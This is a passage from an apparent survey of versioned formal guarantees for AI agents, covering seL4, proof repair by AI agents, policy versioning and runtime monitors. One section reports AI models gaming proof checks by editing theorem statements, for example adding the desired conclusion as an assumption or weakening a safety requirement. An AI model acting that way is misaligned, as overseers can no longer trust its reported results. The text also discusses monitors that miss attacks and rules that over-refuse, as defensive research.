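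Reply capabilities are the closest example in this table to a late exception. A *capability* in seL4 is a token that gives a program the right to do something. Reply capabilities mostly behave like other capabilities, but the kernel creates them on the fly and deletes them after a single use. Creating and deleting capabilities is safe only under many preconditions, which the team had to prove for many new paths through the code. Some of the preconditions turned out to be false, so the team had to write special-case proofs or change existing *invariants* (statements that must hold before and after every operation) and re-prove those for the whole kernel. The number of changed lines was a poor predictor of how much work the change required.

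All of these figures come from the team that did the work, and some are rough estimates. Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote on the project's mailing list that updating the proofs was significant work but sustainable, and that predicting the effort required was "a bit of a black art". Changes that invalidated much of the proof had been rare, partly because the team tried to choose changes that fitted the way seL4 works, which a company can't do with its exceptions. The team also no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, a frequent reason for changing ordinary software.

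The proof has since grown from 200,000 lines to about a million, as Klein and Kolanski (2021) report in *Proof Robustness in the seL4® verification*. An automated system rechecks it when the code or the proof changes. Klein et al. describe an earlier version of this system that also identified which parts of the proof people had to redo, much as a truth maintenance system would.

Klein and Kolanski recommend *abstraction*, which means writing proofs that don't mention details likely to change. The company could do this with the word "sensitive":

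```
sensitive(f)  if  confidential(f).
sensitive(f)  if  credential(f).
blocked(f)    if  sensitive(f).
leak(f)       if  send(f) and sensitive(f).
```

The proof of "no leak" now depends only on the premises that every leaked file is sensitive and every sensitive file is blocked. If someone later adds "sensitive(f) if personal(f)" for files with home addresses, the agent blocks those files and the old proof still works without edits.

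Klein and Kolanski point out, however, that abstraction takes foresight and that a change that breaks it can require a lot of work. The auditor's exception would break this abstraction, because some sensitive files would no longer be blocked.

### Proofs that break although the theorem is still true

A change can break a proof without making the theorem false. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often this happens when programmers *refactor* code, or rewrite it without changing what it does. Their benchmark, RefactorProof, starts from 185 small Lean tasks, each with a program and a specification, and some with a proof that the program meets the specification. Mandiga and Li rewrote the programs mechanically and kept the 458 versions for which Lean could prove that the output matched the original's on every input. They then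 reran the old proofs, unchanged, on the new programs.

The proofs came from two places. The creators of the underlying benchmark had written 46 reference proofs by hand, and three AI models that specialise in theorem proving produced valid proofs for 26 to 31 tasks each. The table gives the average share of variants on which a proof still worked:

| Change to the program | Reference proofs | AI-written proofs (range over three models) |
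| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the result a temporary name | 100% | 100% |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 2.2% | 10.0–25.0% |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18.2% | 20.0–25.0% |
| Swap operands, such as a + b to b + a | 18.2% | 54.5–60.6% |
| Invert a condition and swap its branches | 66.7% | 87.5–100% |

When Mandiga and Li compared AI-written and human-written proofs on the same tasks, the AI-written proofs also held up better overall, by 16 to 20 percentage points. This doesn't show that AI models generally write sturdier proofs than people do, because the comparison covers only 21 to 25 short tasks per model and the people who wrote the reference proofs weren't trying to make them last.

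Nearly all the reference proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its definition. If someone has moved the definition into a helper function, this step produces only a call to the helper, and the rest of the proof gets stuck. The repair is often to add the helper's name to the list of definitions that the proof expands. Mandiga and Li tried such one-identifier edits on 139 failed proofs and repaired 51 of the 54 reference proofs and 58 of the 85 AI-written ones.

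However, we can learn little about late exceptions from these numbers, because RefactorProof changes only the code and keeps the specification fixed. Every variant does what the original program did, so the theorem is still true and a proof must exist. The password rule changed the specification, which made the theorem false. RefactorProof is a better guide to what happens when an engineer tidies up the rules between exceptions.

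### How far AI agents can repair proofs

Several groups have tested AI agents on larger proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) took the proofs out of existing libraries and asked an agent to write them again. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) removed parts of proofs about concurrent programs. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) had an agent prove statements about C programs, and *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) gave a model failed Isabelle proofs to repair.

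| Source | Task | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kan and colleagues | 4,257 lemmas from the core of Iris, a logic for concurrent programs | all |
| Kan and colleagues | 217 lemmas about Rust libraries, 318 about regular languages, 72 new to Lean | all |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | 75 tasks with a gap in one proof | 56–64 (75–85%) |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | 17 modules with many gaps at once | 5–8 (29–47%) |
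| Afonso and colleagues | 280 statements about C programs | 60% |
| Woodcock and colleagues | 12 failed proofs, 180 runs | 138 runs (77%) |

The Iris result is remarkable because a single Iris lemma can take an expert hours or days to prove. Kan and colleagues used Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.7. After each failed attempt, a program returned Coq's error message and the remaining goal, and the agent could retry up to 30 times. The agent proved 79.2% of the Iris core lemmas on the first attempt. The run took about 380 hours of model time, or 321 seconds per lemma. At that speed, writing a new proof may often be easier than working out how to adapt the old one, which weakens Ringer's case for repair tools that analyse the change.

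The lower figures have several explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues gave their agents 20 minutes per task, whether the task had one gap or a whole module of them, and this probably explains part of the drop on modules. The drop still matters because one exception can break many proofs at once. Afonso and colleagues note that, for 200 of their 280 statements, nobody has established which can be proved, so some of the failures may be attempts to prove false statements. The models in these tests are also no longer the newest.

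Woodcock and colleagues compare artificial and real breakages more directly. Six of their 12 tasks came from deleting a working proof, and the other six were proofs that had failed during development. They ran each task three times. Each of the three workflows that allowed several attempts succeeded in all 18 runs on deleted proofs, but in 11 to 14 of 18 on the real failures. Kan and colleagues also worked mainly with deleted proofs, so their perfect score may overstate how well agents would repair proofs that break in practice.

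In all four projects, the statements stayed fixed. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) comes closer to a change of rules. Its system, ACDC, repairs a verified compiler and then updates the correctness proofs, even if the repair changes the *operational semantics*, the formal description of what programs do. *Event-B Agent* (2026) presents an agent that can change a formal model and its proofs together, using a fixed library of edits such as strengthening an invariant. The agent reruns all the proofs after each change to the model, so a proof that the change invalidated can't count as a success.

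### When a repaired proof establishes the wrong thing

An agent that is allowed to edit more than the proof can also make the check pass by changing the theorem. In the CAPRI tests, Isabelle accepted the final result of 144 runs, and in six of these the model had changed text it was supposed to leave alone. In one of the six, it added the desired conclusion as an assumption. Isabelle correctly accepted the proof, because the altered theorem was true. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes the same problem in another project, where a model silently modified statements to make them easier to prove.

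CAPRI uses a written contract that marks which text the model may edit. A separate program checks that everything else matches the original byte for byte. When the model could see and replace only the body of the proof, it succeeded in 29 of 36 runs with no violations. The corresponding workflow with access to the whole file succeeded in 31 of 36 runs with three violations, so the restriction led to only slightly fewer successes.

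Small changes can also add up over a long project. In *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) audited a proof they had developed with ChatGPT's help, about a controller for two connected water tanks. Isabelle accepted the finished version, but 16 of the 100 original declarations had changed. Some of the changes were reasonable, such as definitions for terms that the first draft had left open. Others weakened the result. The main theorem was supposed to establish four requirements, but the final version assumed three of them. The safety requirement had also changed from "below capacity" to "at or below capacity", so a full tank counted as safe.

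Freezing the statements would have prevented this, but a late exception requires someone to change them. The company would therefore need two steps. First, a person decides what the new rules are. Then the rules are frozen and an agent repairs the proof. To see what can go wrong without that separation, suppose the company adds the password rule, gets version 1, and tells an agent only to make the check for "no leak" pass. Each of these edits would do it:

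| Edit to version 1 | Can "no leak" be proved? | Does the agent still send the setup notes? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block files that contain passwords | yes | no |
| Block every requested file | yes | no, nor any other file |
| Assume that every file with a password has a confidential label | yes | yes |
| Delete the new rule for leak | yes | yes |

A proof checker would accept all four.

Version 2, which the first edit produces, still has the old weakness because its proof relies on a list of harmful content. The new list, L₂, includes two kinds where L included one. If someone requests an unlabelled file of customers' home addresses, the agent sends it, even though "no leak" is still a theorem of version 2. Someone has to discover that file before the rules can be corrected, and a faster prover only shortens the time from that discovery to a proof for the corrected rules.

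## Can a guarantee be tied to a numbered version of the exception list?

If the company tells a customer that it has proved "no leak", the claim is correct for version 2, although under version 2 the agent still sends out lists of home addresses. The customer can't judge the claim without knowing which rules it covers. The company can put this information into the theorem in three ways:

- A *fixed* guarantee covers one version: under version v of the rule base, no leak occurs in any situation within its scope.
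- A *parametric* guarantee covers every exception set that meets a stated condition.
- A *relative* guarantee compares two versions: the new one is correct wherever the old one was.

### A theorem about version 4

Version 3 let the agent send confidential files to the auditor, but its definition of harm still counted those sends as leaks. Version 4 adds "not to_auditor(f)" to the first rule for leak:

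```
send(f)     if  requested(f) and not blocked(f).
blocked(f)  if  confidential(f) and not to_auditor(f).
blocked(f)  if  credential(f).
leak(f)     if  send(f) and confidential(f) and not to_auditor(f).
leak(f)     if  send(f) and credential(f).
```

The fixed guarantee is that no stable model of version 4 contains leak(f), for any file f and any input facts of the forms requested(f), confidential(f), credential(f) and to_auditor(f).

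The proof has one case for each rule that could support leak(f). In the first case, the file is confidential and isn't going to the auditor, so the second line of the rule base blocks it. In the second, the file contains a password, so the third line blocks it. Both rules also require send(f), and the agent doesn't send blocked files, so neither rule can support leak(f).

This theorem, like the one for version 0, is about a fixed text, so later discoveries can't make it false, but it doesn't cover version 5.

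### One proof for many versions

Versions 0 to 4 all have the same shape: one sending rule, some blocking rules and some rules for leak. Call the body of each blocking rule a *blocked case*. Call whatever a rule for leak requires besides send(f) a *harmful case*. Both kinds of case may use any input facts except requested(f). The parametric guarantee is then:

> If every file that falls under a harmful case also falls under a blocked case, no leak occurs.

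The condition is sufficient because any leaked file would fall under a harmful case, so the agent would have blocked it. The condition is also necessary because if some file could fall under a harmful case but no blocked case, a request for that file would cause a leak.

| Version | Blocked cases | Harmful cases | Condition met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | confidential | confidential | yes |
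| 1 | confidential | confidential; password | no (unlabelled password files) |
| 2 | confidential; password | confidential; password | yes |
| 3 | confidential and not to the auditor; password | confidential; password | no (confidential files for the auditor) |
| 4 | confidential and not to the auditor; password | confidential and not to the auditor; password | yes |

The company has to prove this theorem only once. For each new version, a solver can check the condition, and if the condition fails, the solver returns the kind of file that would leak. The theorem doesn't cover structural changes, such as a second rule for send or a limit on how many files the agent may send, so those still need a new proof.

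AI agents wrote a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* quotes a form of the theorem that covers data smaller than one gigabyte. By June 2026, Lean (2026) was presenting a theorem with the same name that covers all data up to a maximum size the user chooses. Anyone who cites the theorem by name alone could mean either form.

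Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work for a security company, describe a parametric guarantee for AI agents in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. Their design has two layers of rules, a root policy and an operational policy, and an action needs permission from both. As long as the operational policy can't alter the root policy, no operational policy can allow an action that the root policy forbids. If the file-sending company put its two blocking rules into the root policy, it could add further blocks to the operational policy without a new proof. The auditor's exception weakens a block, so it would have to go into the root policy and need its own proof.

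### Correct wherever the old version was

Automatic program checkers raise an alarm for every assertion they can't prove, so programmers see many of the same alarms again after each release. Many tools hide old alarms by matching their text and position, which can also hide a new fault that happens to look like an old one. Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues (2014), in *Verification Modulo Versions*, instead carry over conditions on what a program receives from outside, such as the value that an external function g returns. There are two kinds:

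- A condition is *sufficient* if the program never fails when it holds.
- A condition is *necessary* if the program is certain to fail when it doesn't hold.

In their first example, the old program stores the value from g in y, and then on some runs it asserts y > 0. The condition y > 0 is sufficient. It isn't necessary, because a run that skips the assertion succeeds whatever y is. Now consider two possible new versions:

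1. The program subtracts 2 from y and then asserts y > 0. If g returns 1, y becomes −1 and the assertion can fail, so y > 0 is no longer sufficient. The new version has a fault that the old one didn't have, although the text of the assertion is the same.
2. The program sets z to y − 2 and asserts z > −12. If g returns a positive number, z is greater than −2, so the assertion holds. Here the text has changed but there is no new fault.

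In another example, the old program asserts y > 0 on some runs and fails on all others. The condition y > 0 is necessary, but no condition on y is sufficient. The new version asserts y > 0 if y is odd and y > 1 if y is even. Every positive even number is greater than 1, so y > 0 is now sufficient and the new version has fixed the fault.

The two theorems generalise these examples. Both assume that we know which places in the new program correspond to which places in the old one.

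- **Regressions.** Take conditions that were sufficient for the old program. If the new program can still fail under them, it has a *regression*: it needs stronger assumptions about its environment than the old one did.
- **Relative correctness.** Take conditions that were necessary for the old program. If the new program can't fail under them, it is correct relative to the old one. If the old program could fail under them, the new one has also fixed a fault.

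Logozzo and colleagues implemented only the method that uses necessary conditions, in a Microsoft checker for C# programs. Sufficient conditions are harder to infer, and one that is too strong can hide real regressions, whereas a necessary condition that is too weak only produces extra alarms.

They tested the tool on the three largest projects of ActorFx, an open-source framework, using two versions about three months apart. The checker raised 826 alarms on the new version alone and 226 with the conditions carried over from the old version, a fall of 72.6%. They then cleared the remaining alarms in a couple of hours by adding annotations, and found some real bugs in the process. On a larger Microsoft code base, the method removed more than half of the alarms in changed code.

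None of this shows that the external functions behave well. The 600 alarms disappeared because the tool assumed the functions behave as they did in the old version's successful runs. A relative guarantee also carries over any faults in the old version, so an agent that is correct relative to version 2 may still send home addresses.

In the file-sending example, version 2 is correct relative to version 1 and removes version 1's only leak. Version 3 is not correct relative to version 2, because it leaks when the auditor requests a confidential file without a password. Version 4 is correct relative to version 3 and appears to fix that leak, but the agent sends the same files under both versions.

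### The same words with a different meaning

The company made "no leak" true in version 4 by changing what counts as a leak. This was reasonable, since the auditor has a right to the files. But an employee who wanted to send confidential files to a friend could add "not to_friend(f)" in the same two places, and "no leak" would still be a theorem.

A customer who reads only the sentence "no leak occurs" can't see that it rules out less in version 4 than in version 2. **The definition of harm therefore needs a version number too.**

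Comparing what the agent does under each version isn't enough to reveal such a change. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) recommends a *decision diff*, a list of the cases that a new policy would newly allow, deny or send for review, which people inspect before the policy takes effect. The diff for version 3 would show the auditor's files as newly allowed, but the diff for version 4 would be empty. The company would also have to publish a diff for the definition of harm, with an entry such as "Sending the auditor a confidential file without a password no longer counts as a leak."

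### What the guarantee has to name

A complete versioned guarantee has to name more than the rules:

| What to name | In the file-sending example | What can go wrong otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and exceptions | The exact text of version 4 | People apply a proof for version 2 to version 4. |
| Definition of harm | The two rules for leak, and who approved them | Someone narrows the definition and nobody notices. |
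| Property | No stable model contains leak(f). | People confuse it with "no leak except under a court order". |
| Permitted inputs | Four kinds of facts, and who may enter them | Another component inserts send(f) directly. |
| Reading of the rules | Stable models | In ordinary logic, "no leak" doesn't follow. |
| Assumptions about the world | Labels are correct, and no other kind of content is harmful | The proof is correct but a file does harm. |
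| Running system | The agent's code, prompt and tools | The agent doesn't follow version 4. |
| Dates | When version 4 came into force | People judge old sends by new rules. |
| Proof and checker | The proof file, the checker's version and the axioms | A faulty checker accepts a false theorem. |

The assumptions include the "only if" halves that a truth maintenance system would record in its labels.

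*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) identifies the running system by a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the agent's definition. Any change to the prompt or tools produces a new hash and retires the old version. Before each task, a program compares the running agent's hash with the registered one.

The version in force can also differ from the one people think is in force. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that a compliance team at a financial company dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores. The agent couldn't use the new policy until a person signed off on it, so it kept applying the old one and demanding the extra check from these applicants. A proof about the new policy would not have covered how the agent treated them.

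Approvals need version numbers for similar reasons. Under the design by Wu and colleagues, changing either policy cancels any approval that the agent hasn't used yet, even if the new policy is at least as strict. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) tests such rules on 18 hand-written sequences of events. The full model handled all 18 correctly, but a variant that kept accepting old approvals after the policy or context changed got 13 right. Because the sequences were hand-picked, these results don't show how often old approvals would cause trouble in practice.

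VeriWeave Govern replays each old request against the policy that applied at the time. It also records when a law takes effect separately from when its text became available, because a company may know about a rule months before it applies.

Naming the checker is useful because checkers can have faults, and two came to light in Lean in 2026. In July, Lean (2026) fixed a bug in the kernel that a malicious program could have used to make it accept any theorem. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a problem outside the kernel, where one of Lean's text functions gave one result according to its logical definition and another when compiled. Trail of Bits used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The fake proof was easy to spot because Lean's list of its axioms included an extra one that accepts the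 results of compiled code as true, so a guarantee that names its axioms would have exposed it.

### The assumptions behind seL4

The seL4 project has published its assumptions for years. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- The hardware works as the model describes.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
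- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct initial state.
- The developers found all the conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.
- For the proof of confidentiality, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow.

The project says of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." For example, one program might get information about another by measuring how long an operation takes, and the proof doesn't cover these timing channels. The theorem is still correct, but its conclusion applies only to the channels in the model. The project also admits that the proof doesn't force the developers to find every condition for the fifth assumption, so readers have to trust that they did.

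Listing the exceptions is better than just claiming that seL4 is secure, because a customer who worries about timing then knows that the proof won't help. Checking the list by hand is also much less work than checking the thousands of lines of code that the proof covers.

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, describe one such warning that turned out to matter. The paper on seL4's confidentiality proof had cautioned that the theorem might still hold even if the kernel, on some new platform, failed to clear processor state that it never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found a channel of this kind on the platform the team had already verified. Two programs that seL4 was supposed to keep apart could have used it to signal to each other. The team then used a more detailed processor model to look for other such state.

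Few people read the list, though. Murray and van Oorschot compare assumptions to the fine print in an insurance policy. In February 2018 they found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free". Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main theorem well enough to teach it.

A fixed guarantee can also be useless to a customer who meets all its assumptions but one. The confidentiality theorem assumes that the kernel doesn't pass on interrupts, the signals devices use to alert programs. Some customers need interrupts and care only about keeping programs' memory separate. A suitable theorem for them may well be true, but nobody had proved it when Murray and van Oorschot wrote. A parametric theorem would have helped if its condition had covered both settings.

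### Policy versions in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon already sells a service that lets a company check a chatbot's answers against a formal policy. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the policy has an editable draft and fixed, numbered versions. A deployed chatbot can refer to a numbered version, so editing the draft doesn't affect it. When the service marks an answer valid or invalid, it reports the rules behind the result and the policy version they come from.

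For example, suppose the policy says that full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months can take parental leave. An employee writes that they work full-time and have been there for 18 months, and the chatbot answers that they are eligible. The check has two steps:

1. Several language models translate the question and answer into logic: full-time is true, months worked is 18, and eligible is true.
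2. A solver checks whether "eligible" follows from the first two statements and the rules.

AWS describes the second step as mathematically sound but warns that the first may contain errors. The proof also covers only what the models translated. In AWS's example, someone says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service may judge the statement valid. This is a small example of an exception discovered late, much like the password in the unlabelled file.

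The solver also doesn't prove that the policy matches the handbook it came from. AWS provides scores for how much of the handbook the rules cover and how accurately they represent it, but these are estimates. The service checks each answer separately, so it doesn't prove a safety property for all runs.

In June 2026, AWS added a tool that rewrites a policy until it passes the customer's tests (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). The tool makes new versions easier to produce, but a policy that passes every test can still be wrong about an untested case.

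### "Safe except where it isn't"

The version 4 guarantee is a substantive claim about the agent, even with its list of exceptions. The exceptions depend only on facts that people can know before the agent acts: the file's label, its contents and who is asking. The theorem could also have been false, as it was for versions 1 and 3. If the company had instead defined the scope as "all situations in which no leak occurs", a sceptic could fairly say that the guarantee amounted to "the agent is safe except where it isn't", because the theorem would be true of any agent.

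A company can still make its guarantee nearly trivial by adding exceptions over time. After someone found the password in the setup notes, the company could have left version 0 unchanged and limited the guarantee to files without passwords. The new theorem would have been true, but the agent would have kept sending the setup notes. If the company did this after every incident, the guarantee would eventually cover only the cases that had never gone wrong.

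Customers can detect this by asking how much each version forbids. The table for version 3 listed eight kinds of requested file, which differ in label, password and recipient. Sending four of these kinds would be a leak under version 0's definition of harm, compared with six under version 2's and five under version 4's. The drop from six to five comes from the auditor's exception, and the company should have to justify it.

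### Nobody can check that the list is complete

The theorem for version 4 needs a fixed list of harms, but not a complete one. The customer, however, cares about real files, and protecting those files depends heavily on the list being complete. Murray and van Oorschot point out that a proof is deductive, so observations can't refute it, but it also can't establish the inductive claim that a real system is secure.

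According to *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour once behaviours become complex enough. Some safe actions therefore have no proof within the system, and an agent that acts only with a proof would sometimes refuse to do something harmless. This is a different problem from a missing exception, which leads the agent to do something harmful even though it has a proof.

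The company can avoid listing harms by listing what is safe instead. If the agent sends a file only after a person has cleared it, the company can prove that every file sent has been cleared. The value of the proof then depends on whether that person notices a password or a home address, and the agent becomes much slower. This may be worthwhile for salary records but probably isn't for the lunch menu.

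### Has the difficulty just moved?

The objection that the difficulty merely moves into the specification is harder to answer. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said of a proposal to verify AI systems against a model of the world that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time studying the threats directly.

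Moving the problem can still help if it leaves fewer places where bugs could be, as the proofs did in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. An AI agent attacked the verified zlib program with 105 million test runs and found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code. It found two bugs, one in a part of the program that had no theorems and one in the software that runs all Lean programs.

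The zlib compression library has an unusually clear specification: decompressing a compressed file must return the original file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that policies for AI agents, by contrast, use words such as "sensitive" and "harmful", whose meaning depends on context. Existing methods usually have a language model translate such policies into logic without checking the result, so there is no guarantee that the formal policy matches the original.

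The file-sending example supports the sceptics. None of its proofs takes more than a few lines, and every late discovery concerned what should count as a leak or who may receive a file. For agents like the file-sending agent, writing the specification is most of the work. The proof helps mainly because it requires a written specification that others can criticise.

### Provably safe AI in 2025 and 2026

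The same disagreement appears in the debate over whether people can build provably safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David "davidad" Dalrymple and others, proposed an architecture with a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the AI's outputs against both. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark set a higher standard, that the laws of physics should make harm impossible however clever the attacker. Such a guarantee would not depend on a list of known attacks, though people would still have to define the harm.

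Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that any safety proof would cover only a simplified picture of the world. Machines that make DNA became a test case. Hatfield-Dodds says verifying that DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A reply on the essay's page says the proposal was narrower and included machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. That guarantee would be tied to a particular version of the list of pathogens, which people would have to keep up to date.

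*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay from early 2025, calls for version control of specifications. It concedes that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model can be imprecise as long as everything in it is true. For example, it can give a temperature as "below 50 degrees" instead of an exact figure. For DNA, a machine could reject any sequence that might help a virus enter human cells, though this would also block some useful gene therapies. The essay accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

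By late 2025, several supporters were emphasising narrower goals. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* recommends using proofs to close the gap between a program and its specification, as one layer of defence among several. It accepts that proofs don't close the gap between the specification and the world, and rejects the idea of proving that an AI is "correct". Tegmark (2025), in a later talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, proposed that people write specifications and AI systems produce ordinary software with proofs that it meets them. In tests by Tegmark's group, AI systems did this for 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures are out of date because AI models have become much better at proofs.

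*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from June 2025, is similarly modest. It lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but allows for guarantees that hold only with some probability or cover only parts of a system.

Faster progress in AI also changed the largest public programme in this area, Safeguarded AI, which the British research agency ARIA funds. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme would stop selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this work, because it expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities. The money went into tools for writing and checking formal models instead. The programme had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international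 agreement on this had become less likely, and that the programme would start with cybersecurity.

Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs but that modelling and specification would remain the harder part. Ammann's plan is largely consistent with this. According to the plan, as AI systems take over more of the proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to understand and check. The plan therefore includes funding for tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions, and for a system that stores every version of a specification together with its proofs.

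## What can be guaranteed while a running system is still acquiring exceptions?

Suppose an agent is running version 4 of the file-sending rules, and on Monday an employee notices that it has sent out a list of customers' home addresses. The company needs until Thursday to decide what counts as personal data, build a scanner that recognises it, write version 5 and prove "no leak" for that version. Requests keep arriving in the meantime, and the company's only theorem uses a definition of harm that the company no longer accepts.

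Switching the agent off would stop the leaks and all deliveries with them. A milder measure is a temporary block on every file that nobody has reviewed:

```
blocked(f)  if  not reviewed(f).
```

An employee enters the new input fact reviewed(f) after reading f. A new blocking rule can't cause a leak, so the theorem for version 4 still holds and the rule can go live on Monday. Deliveries slow down, including those to the auditor. On Thursday the company removes the rule. Removing a block needs checking, but the proof for version 5 is ready by then.

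The temporary rule has no effect on the weeks before Monday. During those weeks, what happened to the addresses depended on how the agent handles cases its rules don't cover.

### Four ways to treat an uncovered case

| Choice | Safety | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow it | Harms that nobody has listed go through. | No legitimate request fails for lack of a rule. |
| Refuse it | Unlisted harmful actions don't happen, though a refusal can do harm too. | Legitimate requests fail until someone writes a rule. |
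| Abstain and ask a person | Depends on whether the person recognises the harm. | Requests wait, and most questions are false alarms. |
| Pass it to an unverified judge, such as a language model | The judge catches some harms and misses others, and no theorem covers its decisions. | Decisions are quick, but some legitimate requests fail. |

Versions 0 to 4 allow uncovered files because of the form of the sending rule. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles written policies into automatic checks on an agent's tool calls and distinguishes two forms of check. A prohibition blocks a call while some condition holds, and a precondition blocks it until some condition holds. If the relevant fact is missing, the prohibition lets the call through and the precondition stops it. The condition "not blocked(f)" works as a prohibition, whereas "cleared(f)", a fact that a person adds after looking at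 the file, is a precondition.

One of their experiments shows that moving towards refusal can make an agent less useful. In a simulated Slack workspace, one prohibition never fired because it depended on an argument that the tool didn't take. An automatic repair replaced it with a broader check that errs towards refusal. Attacks that led to a harmful call fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

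Refusals can also leave a system unable to proceed. A language model translated the instruction to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two lookup tools that perform it. Simple checks against the list of tools repaired or rejected 37% of the model's candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a shop because of structural faults like this one.

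*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also refuses by default. Each task comes with the smallest set of tools and resources it needs, and the system blocks everything else. Before deployment, a solver looks for any combination of recorded facts that the policy would permit but that violates a stated security requirement. When none remains, the developers freeze the policy, so the solver's result stays valid for the policy in use. But an exception found after deployment has to wait for the next round of offline work.

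Asking a person works only if the questions are rare enough for people to take them seriously. If one run in 1,000 is an attack and a monitor flags 5% of the harmless runs, people see about 50 false alarms for every real attack.

A language model can answer questions without fatigue, but it makes mistakes. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code that uses a model to judge each proposed command. It missed 29 of 344 attacks and raised false alarms in 155 of 1,590 harmless runs. When the researchers gave it their security policy, false alarms fell to 55, but missed attacks rose to 37. It could also reach different verdicts on the same run.

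### Checking a proof's assumptions while the system runs

A program can watch for exceptions that show up in the system's own behaviour. The best-developed method comes from work on software-controlled machines. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) explains it with the example of a water tank that must never overflow.

Let x be the water level and m the maximum. The controller sets the flow f, where a negative f drains the tank, and it acts at least once every ε seconds. The model lets it choose any flow in this range:

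> −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

At most ε seconds pass before the controller acts again, so the level rises by at most ε · (m − x)/ε = m − x and cannot exceed the maximum, m. In the model, the level also cannot fall below zero. The theorem is that a level that starts between 0 and m stays in that range.

A real tank may not behave like the model, so ModelPlex derives a monitor from the model and proves that the monitor is correct. The monitor checks whether the model could have moved from one measurement to the next. If so, the theorem already covers the new state, which, in the words of *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), "inherits the safety proof". The monitor also checks each flow the controller chooses before that flow takes effect, so the controller itself needs no proof.

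For example, in a tank with m = 100 litres, x = 96 and ε = 5 seconds, the controller may choose a flow of at most 0.8 litres per second. It chooses 0.5, so the model predicts 98 litres after four seconds, but the sensor reads 99. The tank hasn't overflowed, but water is coming in from a source the model omits, so the theorem no longer applies and the monitor triggers a fallback, such as draining at 1 litre per second.

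Draining lowers the level here because the unexplained inflow is about 0.25 litres per second, but it wouldn't if the inflow were 2 litres per second. Mitsch and Platzer can therefore guarantee safety after an alarm only if there is a known limit on how far the real system can differ from the model.

An alarm also doesn't mean anything dangerous has happened. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) has a proof that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height, assuming the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Every real ball loses some, so it sets off the alarm, even though losing speed only makes it bounce lower. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the monitoring method to systems whose state the sensors can't fully observe.

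The company could build a similar monitor for the file-sending agent. It would check that someone had requested every file sent and that no rule blocked it, and that input facts took only the four permitted forms. This would catch an agent that departs from version 4, or another component that inserts send(budget) directly. It would not have caught the home addresses, because the agent followed version 4 exactly when it sent them. Likewise, the tank's monitor would stay silent if someone poisoned the water. **A run-time monitor can detect that a system has left its model, but not that the model's definition of harm is missing a case.**

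### Rules that change during deployment

To learn about a missing harm, a system needs someone to tell it that a decision was wrong. VEPA, the October 2026 system by Nguyen and colleagues, turns such feedback into new formal rules while the agent is running:

1. A language model converts each action into a *typed event*, the record with eight fields described earlier. It enters "unknown" where it can't determine a value.
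2. The active rules allow or refuse the event. If none applies, the policy abstains.
3. After each round, the system receives the correct decision for some of the events (half of them in the main experiments).
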